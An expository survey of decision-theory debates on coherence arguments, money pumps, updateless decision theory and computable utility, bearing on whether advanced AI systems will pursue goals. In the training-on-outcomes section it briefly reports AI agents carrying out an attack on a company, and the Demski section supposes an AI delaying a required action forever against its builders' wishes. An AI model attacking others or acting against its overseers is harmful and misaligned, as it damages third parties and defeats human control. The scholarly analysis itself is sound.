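Grace objects that Shah considers only what coherence logically implies. Even if a coherent agent could behave in any way, some behaviour may be much more likely. She also argues that being able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on what the agent actually believes and wants.

Her example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user:

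| Step | What the program agrees to | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary membership | $5 |
| 2 | membership with morning classes | $7 |
| 3 | a discount for using the gym only in the evening | $6 |

It ends up paying a dollar more than the original price for a membership that no longer covers the mornings. An observer could suppose that it enjoys agreeing to things, and its behaviour does fit some utility function. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims inconsistently from one offer to the next, then its own desires give it a reason to change how it chooses.

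Grace uses two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to explain how two agents can behave alike but differ internally. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither person will let the other drive. The second car will probably leave once the couple resolves the argument.

This is a realist view of utility. A constructivist can't distinguish the two cars until one of them moves. Grace can reply that the cars behave differently over time, so choice eventually reveals the difference between them.

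She thinks agents that become more coherent will usually also become more goal-directed. Suppose a creature is indifferent about trading any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen for a red one. If it sorts out its preferences, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wants. An AI system that starts out wanting money or points will probably end up wanting them more consistently, and is unlikely to turn into a robot that cares only about its next twitch.

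Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. An AI Impacts page that Grace mostly wrote lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to make the problem a priority. It must also see the loss as a reason to change. The fruit buyer might instead infer that losing three cents is good, since each of the three trades that led to the loss was an improvement. Designers and competition could exert similar pressure from outside.

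Shah answered that Grace's argument works if we assume the agent cares about things, probably simple ones. But he thinks this assumes from the start that the agent has goals. Grace partly agrees, since she says the pressure may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. They differ mainly over what most needs explaining. Shah wants a reason to think an AI system will have goals at all, while Grace thinks that once it has some, however muddled, it will tend to pursue them more effectively.

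Grace lists Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, as agreeing with Shah. Ngo objects to using utilities to reason about how to design AI systems. He compares this to designing an artificial liver using a theory of triage that gives every patient a number of health points. The points may help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but they don't measure anything in the body. He thinks the same is true of utilities. To apply Grace's argument to a real system, we would have to know which parts of the system count as preferences, and Grace says this is unclear.

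### Whether inconsistent agents must lose

Shah and his critics mostly took for granted that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will lose something. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that anyone has proved this. By a coherence theorem he means a proof that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless we can represent her as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect she cares about, and better in none. He goes through the results that writers on AI had cited:

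| Result | What it says | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | agents who satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | it doesn't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | they restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | a plan for responding to observations is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

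Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But you may well still have no preference, in which case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no single utility function represents her preferences.

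There is a money pump for such an agent. She swaps the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She has lost a dollar. However, her preferences also allowed her to refuse either swap. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that she strictly disprefers to one she turned down earlier. Having given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that if she can foresee the trades and reason backwards from the end, this rule never requires her to act against her preferences.

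#### Objections to Thornley

Shah responded with a small theorem of his own. Let m(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, with a negative amount meaning that she would demand payment. Suppose no series of moves that returns her to where she started would earn a trader money overall. Then

m(1, 2) + m(2, 3) + m(3, 1) ≤ 0.

If she would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, the first two terms are positive, so the third must be negative. She would therefore demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1, so her preferences aren't circular. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it excludes only circular preferences and does not show that she maximises expected utility. It also gives her a definite price for every move, which already rules out preferential gaps. Shah then accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's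 sense, though he found the definition odd and thought that he and others had already made the substantive criticism.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who uses money pumps to defend the axioms in a 2022 book, rejects the rule about past options. When the agent is choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the whole egg is no longer available, and he holds that it should not affect her choice. Thornley replied that Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of how systems will behave. Advanced systems might well follow the rule, particularly if they have good memories, because it protects them from money pumps without making them act against their preferences.

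Some readers suspected that an agent who follows the rule becomes complete after all, since each option she turns down restricts what she may choose later. Thornley answered that this happens only once she has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also described how choices could reveal a gap. Suppose an agent chooses the egg over the album and then freely swaps it for the album, so she seems to have no strict preference. If she now refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, she isn't indifferent either. This test assumes that she cares only about what she ends up with. If she may also care about the history of her swaps, Shah's construction explains her choices as easily as anyone else's.

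Thornley and Shah therefore reach a similar conclusion about AI from different assumptions about what utility may depend on. If it may depend on whole histories, every agent maximises some utility function, whether or not it has goals. An agent may fail to maximise any utility function and still avoid exploitation if utility may depend only on what the agent ends up with. Thornley concludes that money-pump arguments give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. He agrees with Shah that there may be other reasons to expect them to pursue goals.

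### Training on outcomes

The most obvious other reason is how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to a high score. In 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had popularised the arguments that Shah criticised, wrote that Shah had missed how the original argument works in practice. He argued that almost any training process that scores later results will penalise strategies that run in circles, as natural selection does in animals. A strong preference for a history full of circular trades would not survive such training. He cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and argued that systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

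A defender of Shah replied that this argument has two parts, and that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume the first without saying so. The first part is that a system will care about outcomes. The second is that a capable system that cares about outcomes will act consistently and seek resources. Facts about training can support the first part, especially now that developers reward systems for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. But these facts about how people build AI don't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences. The defender strongly expects powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He thinks it matters that nobody has proved this, because it may still be possible to build systems that also care about other things.

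Shah also came to think that deep reinforcement learning is more likely to produce very capable systems than he had once believed, and that it would probably, though not certainly, make them strongly goal-directed. This doesn't affect his original argument, which was about what follows from coherence alone.

The two sides also argued about a classroom of teenagers trading stocks with pretend money. The teenagers don't care how much money they finish with, but love to make share prices match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who did want the money could easily exploit them, but the teenagers would still be getting what they wanted. The other side replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. This is a good reason to expect consistent trading in a market that lasts, even if many entrants have no interest in profit. It applies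 to AI systems to the extent that they have to compete for resources to keep running.

Training is only indirect evidence of what a system wants, because it scores only behaviour. A system that wants its code to pass the tests may get the same scores as one that wants to go through the steps of writing such code. Training would then favour neither, unless one is easier to learn. The two would behave differently only in a new situation, such as one where the usual steps no longer produce code that passes.

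## Updateless decision theory and preferences over programs

The twitching robot's utility function covers whole histories, but only of one world. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed a utility function that covers the histories of many worlds at once. Dai posted the proposal on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and it later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai treats each world as a computer program, and his agent has preferences about how these programs run.

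The agent is a program that can read its own code. Its decision algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and observations, and returns an output Y. If a larger program runs S, a different output from S changes how the rest of that program runs. On this picture, the physical universe is a very large program that runs S.

The output of S also affects some programs that don't contain S. Suppose one of them contains S′, which is written differently but, as a matter of mathematics, always gives the same output as S. An agent that settles the output of S then also settles the output of S′. Dai calls such effects logical consequences.

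### The coin and the predictor

Dai illustrates the proposal with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. Omega, a being that predicts agents very well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so Omega asks for the money.

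An agent that updates on how the coin landed will refuse to pay, because it can no longer win the $10,000. Dai's agent considers how the world program runs for each side of the coin.

| Output on heads | Money if heads | Money if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays. Omega need not be a perfect predictor, since the possible gain is a hundred times the cost. The agent should pay as long as doing so increases Omega's chance of predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

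The theory is "updateless" because the agent never removes the tails run from its calculation. In most situations it still acts as an updating agent would. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn holding five red and five white, and the agent scores points for accurate predictions. If the first ball is red, S receives the input "red". Its output for that input affects only the runs in which the first ball was red, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those. So its best prediction is a 4/9 chance of red, the same as an updating agent's.

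### The algorithm

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the algorithm formally. To build such an agent, a designer must specify:

- a list of programs P₁, P₂, and so on;
- the inputs that S might receive and the outputs it might return;
- for each program Pᵢ, the execution histories it might produce, as far as the agent or its designer knows (an execution history is the full record of what a program does when it runs, its output included);
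- a utility function U, which gives a number to every vector E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ containing one history for each program;
- a function M, which Dai calls the mathematical intuition.

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that all the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on receiving X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. When S receives X, it calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

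for every possible output Y and returns the one with the highest value.

In the mugging, P₁ can be the world where the coin lands heads and P₂ the world where it lands tails, and U is the average of the money in the two worlds. If Omega predicts perfectly and the output is "pay", M gives probability 1 to the vector ⟨$0, $10,100⟩, so paying has an expected utility of 5,050.

How a program runs is a mathematical fact, but M is a probability because the agent may be unable to work that fact out. For example, it may have to guess what Omega's prediction code returns. Dai leaves open how to calculate M, and treats maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder. A second open problem is how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about a program.

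### When the utility function splits

U can be any function of the whole vector. It takes a simpler form if what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Dai says that we can then represent its preferences with a weight for each program and a utility for each run:

U(E) = Σᵢ pᵢ · u(Eᵢ).

This looks like ordinary expected utility, with programs as the states and their runs as the outcomes. It requires two things of the agent's preferences. First, U must be a sum of separate parts, v₁(E₁) + v₂(E₂) if there are two programs. This is possible exactly when

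U(a, c) + U(b, d) = U(a, d) + U(b, c)

for all histories a and b of P₁ and all histories c and d of P₂. In other words, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of ⟨a, c⟩ or ⟨b, d⟩ and an even chance of ⟨a, d⟩ or ⟨b, c⟩. Both lotteries give each program the same chances of the same histories, and differ only in how they pair them.

An agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate in the two programs passes this test, but one that cares about the product of the two amounts fails. To the second agent, an even chance of ⟨1, 1⟩ or ⟨9, 9⟩ is worth (1 + 81)/2 = 41, while an even chance of ⟨1, 9⟩ or ⟨9, 1⟩ is worth 9. It fails only because it is uncertain how the programs will run. If it always knew, it would only need to rank the vectors, and ranking them by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, which has a separate term for each program.

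Second, v₁ and v₂ must be multiples of a single function u. An agent that wants as much chocolate as possible in P₁ and as little as possible in P₂ has a utility function that splits into two parts, but no single u for chocolate fits both. If we let u depend on which program a history comes from, the agent's choices would not fix the weights, because we could raise a program's weight and lower the utility of its runs to match, just as we could with Mr Smith's probabilities.

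### An agent that wants matching outputs

Suppose an agent wants two programs to print the same digit, 0 or 1, and doesn't care which.

| | P₂ prints 0 | P₂ prints 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ prints 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P₁ prints 1 | 0 | 1 |

If U were a sum v₁ + v₂, the utilities of the two matching vectors and those of the two non-matching vectors would have the same total, v₁(0) + v₂(0) + v₁(1) + v₂(1). But the matching pair adds up to 2 and the non-matching pair to 0, so no weights and single-run utilities can represent this agent.

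In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai (2009) says an agent satisfies Independence if its preferences about one possible world don't depend on what it expects in the others. This agent violates Independence because it wants P₁ to print 0 if P₂ prints 0, and 1 if P₂ prints 1.

The agent can still choose sensibly. If it controls only P₁, and M gives a 70 per cent chance that P₂ prints 0, then printing 0 has an expected utility of 0.7 and printing 1 has 0.3. Its preferences satisfy the axioms if we count whole vectors as outcomes, but violate the sure-thing principle if an outcome is only what happens in one program. The mother who wanted to toss a coin for the treat was in the same position, because on heads she cared about what would have happened on tails.

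In the discussion below his post, Dai gave an example. An agent may choose one of three boxes. Two are free and transparent, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. If utility depends only on the fruit and the money, the third box is never the best choice, because the average of two utilities can't exceed both of them. But if P₁ is the world where the coin lands heads and P₂ the world where it lands tails, an agent may prefer ⟨apple, orange⟩, meaning an apple in P₁ and an orange in P₂, to both ⟨apple, apple⟩ and ⟨orange, orange⟩. It will then pay the penny. Dai added that we can't say such an agent has a belief about whether the real world is P₁ or P₂.

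Someone who just enjoys surprises might also buy the opaque box. To tell the two apart, we could toss the coin, show that it landed tails, say which fruit the buyer would have received on heads, and offer a free choice between an apple and an orange. An agent that wants variety across worlds would choose the fruit it would not have received on heads. Someone who just enjoys surprises has no reason to base the choice on what would have happened on heads.

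The usual defence of independence, that a coin which lands heads can't also land tails, has less force if all the programs really run. Dai pointed out a related problem in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who or where one is, rather than about what the world is like. An agent that has a copy may not know which of the two it is. Since both exist, it seems reasonable for the agent to want one to get an apple and the other an orange.

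#### Choosing a whole policy

Because of a flaw in the algorithm, the agent that wants matching outputs can fail to get them even when it controls both programs. Suppose P₁ runs S with the input 1, P₂ runs S with the input 2, and each prints whatever S returns. On input 1, S needs an estimate of what it would return on input 2. If M gives a 60 per cent chance of 0, S returns 0. On input 2, M might give a 60 per cent chance that S returns 1 on input 1, and then S returns 1. The outputs then differ, and the formal statement doesn't exclude this pair of estimates.

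Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, avoids the problem. As McAllister states it, the agent compares functions f from inputs to outputs, before it considers any particular input:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

The example has four such functions. Two return the same digit for both inputs and have a utility of 1, and the other two have a utility of 0. The agent picks one of the first two and looks up that function's output for the input it receives.

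### Beliefs or degrees of concern

When U does split, the weights enter the calculation exactly as probabilities do. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four accounts of what they measure and finds a difficulty in each.

| What is real | What the weights measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| one possible world | belief about which world is real | it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
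| all possible worlds | belief about which world I am in | before I observe anything, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
| all, to different degrees | how real each world is | the degrees seem arbitrary |
| all possible worlds | how much I care about each world | what I care about seems arbitrary |

Dai leans towards the last account because he thinks some arbitrariness is unavoidable and is easier to accept in values than in beliefs. For example, a popular proposal gives more weight to worlds produced by shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose before looking at any evidence.

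A commenter objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well care only about pleasant worlds, such as those where wishes come true. Dai replied that people don't care only about those worlds. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he probably already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point, but said he also had evidence, because he had tried wishing when he was younger and it hadn't worked. That evidence can't settle the matter by itself, because his memories fit equally well with possible worlds where wishes fail until today and succeed from tomorrow, and he must already give those worlds little weight.

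Scott Garrabrant's view is similar to Dai's. In Garrabrant's *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, a 90 per cent chance of heads means caring nine times as much about the futures where the coin lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Garrabrant maintains that people with other beliefs can still be wrong. They could, for example, miscalculate what their own weights imply, which is how Dai explains wishful thinking.

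#### Bets that depend on values

Matolcsi (2026) argues in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that neither a formal starting distribution nor betting odds can define probability in general. One of his examples is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep before experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p, decided by a separate random draw. The value of p at which she is indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads.

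If she chooses the bet on heads, she has a 1/2 chance of one chocolate. If she chooses the random draw, she can expect ½ · p + ½ · 2p = 1.5p chocolates. So if two chocolates that she forgets are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. But perhaps a second chocolate adds nothing when she has forgotten the first. Then only the chance of getting at least one matters, and she is indifferent when

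½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½,

which makes p about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads depends on how she values a repeated experience.

For everyday questions, Matolcsi defines probabilities by bets whose prize is a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. This is an attempt to find the prize Savage needed for Mr Smith, one worth the same in every state. It fails for some questions, such as how likely it is that we live in a simulation, because we have to decide whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi declines to give probabilities in such cases and asks what decision depends on the answer.

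The same dispute arises in physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world divides into branches, each with a weight. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that a rational agent who knows this will maximise the average utility of the branches, treating the weights as probabilities. Schwarz (2009), in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, objects that the proof relies on Savage's mistaken view of human values. Someone who is about to divide into two successors might want them to fare equally well. She might prefer both having a utility of 5 to one having 5 and the other 12, but also prefer both having 12 to one having 12 and the other 5. Her preferences have the same structure as those of the agent that wants matching outputs, so no weights can represent them.

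#### Why the division matters

Dai raised the question partly because of a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI would work out what an idealised humanity wants. The AI would correct people's false beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. If someone gives very little weight to a certain kind of world, the AI must decide whether that weight is a mistake or reflects what she cares about, and her choices may not show which.

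Dai cites an observation by Vladimir Nesov that makes the division look even more like a convention. Suppose all utilities are positive. If we multiply each world's probability by its utility and rescale the results to add up to 1, we get a second probability function. The two probability functions together represent the same preferences as the original probabilities and utilities. We can also mix them until it is unclear which one stands for beliefs.

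Dai suggests two reasons people nevertheless have the division they do. It saves effort, because new evidence changes only one of the two functions. It also helps people share information. If two people started with the same beliefs and one has since learned a lot, she can tell the other her conclusions without repeating all the evidence. These reasons could explain why the division is useful even if there is no deeper fact about where it lies.

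### Programs and the functions they compute

Two programs can compute the same thing in different ways. To add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one program might perform 99 additions, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and divides by 2. Both print 5,050, but their execution histories have almost nothing in common. An agent that cares only about the function a program computes must be indifferent between them, but Dai's agent can prefer one to the other because its utility function is defined over execution histories.

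This freedom is necessary if worlds are programs. A program that simulates a universe might print a single number, or nothing at all. Everything that happens to the people in that universe happens while the program runs, so an agent that cares about them has to care about more than the output.

But the agent probably shouldn't care about every step. Suppose two programs simulate the same universe, but one updates the stars before the planets and the other updates the planets first. Few people would want to count these as different outcomes, so the agent needs a principle of individuation for runs, just as Broome needed one for holidays. It also needs one for the list of programs, because if both versions are on the list with equal weights, the universe they share counts twice.

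Even an agent that cares only about the functions that programs compute may act differently depending on which of two equivalent programs is on its list, because it may be able to prove what one will print but not what the other will.

### Programs as options

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) models agents who choose among programs, rather than agents who have preferences about how a given list of programs runs. It starts from the objection that real decisions rarely come with a set of states and a set of outcomes. People choose between things like buying shares and leaving their money in the bank, perhaps after checking something first. So each option is a program built from primitive choices and yes-or-no tests, such as "if the forecast is for rain, take the umbrella, else leave it".

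| Program | Forecast is for rain | Forecast is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take |
| Never take it | leave | leave |
| Take it only if rain is forecast | take | leave |
| Take it only if dry weather is forecast | leave | take |

The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of programs that, for every combination of test results, lead to the same primitive choices the same number of times. If the agent finds every program in the first list except the last at least as good as its counterpart in the second, she must find the last program in the second list at least as good as the last program in the first. In the table, the first two programs lead to one "take" and one "leave" under either forecast, and so do the last two. So if a walker finds always taking the umbrella at least as good as taking it only when rain is forecast, she must find taking it only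 when dry weather is forecast at least as good as never taking it. In both comparisons, the programs differ only in whether she takes the umbrella when the forecast is dry. The axiom implies transitivity and a version of the sure-thing principle.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies a form of cancellation if and only if we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some set of states and some set of outcomes. The proof constructs both sets, along with the probabilities and utilities. If her preferences are complete, the states can be the possible combinations of test results. If they aren't, we may need several pairs of probability and utility functions to describe her, and one program counts as at least as good as another only if it does so under every pair. The states then also record the different ways she might complete her preferences.

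#### The price of constructing outcomes

The proof first gives each primitive choice a separate utility for each state, so that taking the umbrella may be worth more if rain is forecast. Then it changes the outcomes, so that "umbrella, with rain forecast" and "umbrella, with dry weather forecast" are different outcomes, each with its own utility. Savage answered the case of Mr Smith in the same way. Here the outcomes can always be redefined like this because nobody fixed them beforehand, so there is no formal difference between state-dependent utility and the ordinary kind. Blume and colleagues deny that they get expected utility without further justification. They think it makes sense to speak of beliefs and desires in such cases only if something outside their theory justifies the chosen outcomes.

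The probabilities are also far from unique. Suppose there are one test t and two primitive choices a and b, and the agent's ranking is

a > (if t then a else b) > (if t then b else a) > b.

This shows that she prefers a to b and, if the utilities of a and b don't depend on t, that she thinks t is more likely than not. Her probability for t could still be 0.51 or 0.99. Savage avoids this ambiguity by giving his agent preferences over infinitely many acts, including acts nobody could perform.

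#### Equivalent programs

Cancellation also requires an agent to be indifferent between programs she regards as equivalent, such as "if rain is forecast, take it, else leave it" and "if rain is not forecast, leave it, else take it". Unlike Dai's agent, she can't care how a program reaches its result. But which programs she regards as equivalent depends on her theory of the world, the set of tests she assumes always come out true.

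Blume and colleagues use this to model a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others on lung cancer treatments. When the figures were given as numbers of survivors, for instance that 90 out of 100 patients lived through surgery and the period after it, 18 per cent of people preferred radiation to surgery. When the same figures were given as numbers of deaths, 44 per cent did. Someone whose theory doesn't connect 90 survivors with 10 deaths can answer differently in the two cases and satisfy every axiom.

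This describes the pattern well, but few adults would deny the connection if asked. Their "theory" must therefore include only the knowledge they happen to use when they choose. That makes it harder to call their choices rational, even though the choices satisfy the axioms.

### Whether utility must be computable

Dai's agent is a program that calculates with its utility function, so it seems the function must be computable. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that this requirement is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose a history is an infinite string of zeros and ones. A utility function is computable if some program can read the string and, for any margin of error we choose, print the utility to within that margin and stop. A program that stops has read only finitely many digits, so the remaining digits can make hardly any difference to the utility.

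Demski's example is a button that an agent can press on any day in a world that never ends. In a slightly stronger version, pressing the button on day n has a utility of 10 − 1/n, which is 9 on the first day, 9.5 on the second and 9.9 on the tenth. Never pressing it has a utility of −10. The nth digit of the string is 1 if the agent presses the button on day n.

No program can compute this function. Suppose one could, and we asked it for the utility of the string that contains only zeros, to within 1. It would print something close to −10 after reading, say, a thousand digits. But it would then print the same number for a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, even though the utility of that history is almost 10. No finite observation can show that the agent will never press the button, because it may still do so the next day.

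There is also no best day to press the button, because the next day is always better. If only finitely many things can happen each day, every computable utility function over infinite histories has a best history, so a function without one can't be computable. An uncomputable function can still have a best history, though. If pressing earlier were slightly better than pressing later, the first day would be best, but no program could compute the function, because even a very late press would still be far better than none.

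This preference is easy to understand, since many people would like to put off an unpleasant task for as long as possible but would be sorry never to have done it. That counts against the view that the requirement usefully excludes paradoxical preferences.

#### Utilities for events

Demski would keep the preference but no longer require the agent to calculate utility from a complete history. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory assigns desirability to propositions, so "I never press the button" can have a utility of −10 directly. The agent then only needs a probability for this event and a way of revising it.

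In Demski's version, pressing the button is worth 10 on any day. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on.

| Days without a press | Probability that it ever presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent can work out every number in the table, though no program can compute the utility of a complete history. It presses the button now because that guarantees it 10.

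If later presses are better, the agent can still evaluate its options, but no day is best. Let d be the probability the agent assigns to never pressing the button if it doesn't press today. Waiting is worth at most 10(1 − d) − 10d = 10 − 20d, and pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. If d stays at 1 per cent, the agent will therefore press by the fifth day. But if d shrinks fast enough, the agent may wait forever, confident every day that it will press later.

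Demski accepts that this can happen to agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. The method doesn't guarantee true beliefs about questions that no program can settle, and whether the agent ever stops procrastinating can be one of them. Demski counts this as a problem for AI alignment, because the system's builders might strongly object to its waiting forever, even though its beliefs were always coherent.

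#### Objections to Demski

A reviewer on the forum argues that the probabilities in the button example are unusually convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can easily simulate any number of days. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. In this case, attaching utility to events only moves the difficulty from the utilities to the probabilities. An agent could still act on an estimate, but then Demski has to explain what makes one estimate better than another, and the reviewer doubts that logical induction does so.

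The reviewer also asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones thoroughly first. Demski later explained that he had combined three points: beliefs can attach directly to events, utilities can too, and a utility function no program can compute seems less strange if the agent works only with expectations about events. The objection about random programs affects only the third point.

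The second point has a separate motivation, which is that a utility function over arrangements of particles has to include a way of recognising people or beauty in them, and may have to change whenever the theory of physics does. An agent that assigns utilities to events can care about people directly. The reviewer agrees that the problem is real but says Demski only hints at a solution, because he doesn't say in what language the agent describes events or how its utilities change as it learns. The reviewer also thinks that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the problem without giving up utility functions, though it requires some restrictive assumptions.

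How the agent receives a history matters a lot. A program that has to read an infinite string can never find out that the button stays unpressed, but it could print −10 at once if it received the words "never press it" instead. Finite descriptions bring back a different problem, since an agent may not know which history a description describes. "Press the button when this program halts" is a clear plan, but if the program never halts, it is the same plan as "never press it", and the agent may have no way to find that out.

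With finitely many outcomes, the requirement is much easier to meet. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* develops a computable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Suppose a program takes any two lotteries with fractions as probabilities and outputs which one the walker with the umbrella prefers, or that she is indifferent. To compute the utility of the comfortable walk from her preferences, we first have the program compare it with a lottery that gives a 1/2 chance of the best walk and otherwise the worst. If she prefers the comfortable walk, we raise the chance to 3/4, and if she prefers the lottery, we lower it to 1/4. Each comparison halves the range in which the utility can lie, so ten comparisons determine it to within a thousandth.

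## Future Tuesdays and limits on the content of preferences

A utility function can be easy to compute and still seem absurd. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. He doesn't care at all about pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. But once a Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Philosophers call this Future Tuesday Indifference.

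Parfit stipulates that the man knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one it hurts. The man also knows that the calendar is a convention, and he has no other belief that might justify his indifference.

### The man's utility function

Let x(d) be the amount of pain he will feel on day d. On day t, he ranks his possible futures by

Uₜ = −Σ wₜ(d) · x(d),

where the sum covers today and all later days. The weight wₜ(d) is 0 if d is a future Tuesday, and 1 if d is today or any other future day. Suppose the operation would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Monday, the Tuesday operation has a utility of 0 and the Wednesday operation has −1, so he books it for Tuesday.

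Parfit doesn't say how the man deals with risk, so suppose he ranks lotteries by the expected value of this function. On any day, his preferences then satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They are complete and transitive because he is comparing numbers. They satisfy continuity because, as the chance of the better prize rises, a lottery's expected utility passes through every value between the utilities of its two prizes. They satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, can't reverse the order of their expected utilities. He would accept certain agony on Tuesday to escape a one in a thousand chance of the Wednesday operation, since the agony has a utility of 0 and the risk has an expected utility of −0.001.

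He can satisfy Savage's axioms too, if there is a limit to how much pain he could suffer and the description of each outcome includes the day. Suppose the hospital will toss a coin to decide between Tuesday and Wednesday, and the man can order a painkiller in advance. He would pay for one that works only on Wednesday but not for one that works only on Tuesday. A theorist who described outcomes only as amounts of pain would wrongly conclude that he was certain the toss would select Wednesday, which is the same kind of mistake she would make about the devastated husband.

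### When Tuesday comes

On Tuesday morning, the weight on that day's pain rises from 0 to 1, and he regrets his booking.

| Day on which he judges | Tuesday operation | Wednesday operation | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | −1 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | −10 | −1 | Wednesday |

This reversal breaks none of the axioms. They restrict the preferences an agent has at one time, and he has a consistent set on Monday and another on Tuesday.

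However, he is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the hospital has booked him for Wednesday and charges a dollar for each change, which is less than he would pay to get the day he prefers. On Monday he pays to move the operation to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he pays to move it back, which leaves him with his original appointment and two dollars poorer.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, describes the same problem for a more ordinary agent. Subira values immediate pleasure fully, but her concern falls steeply with delay before levelling off. She would pay to exchange five units of pleasure in one month for ten units in two months. Shortly before the first month ends, she would pay to exchange them back. Since Robert Strotz's work in 1955, theorists have proved that only one systematic way of discounting the future avoids such reversals. This is exponential discounting,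 in which each extra day of delay reduces the weight of an experience by the same proportion. If the weight falls by 10 per cent a day, then

wₜ(d) = 0.9ᵈ⁻ᵗ = 0.9⁻ᵗ · 0.9ᵈ.

The factor 0.9⁻ᵗ is the same for every future day, so as time passes it multiplies the whole utility function by a positive number, which doesn't change any preference. But when the Tuesday man wakes up on a Tuesday, that day's weight changes while Wednesday's stays the same, so his preferences can reverse.

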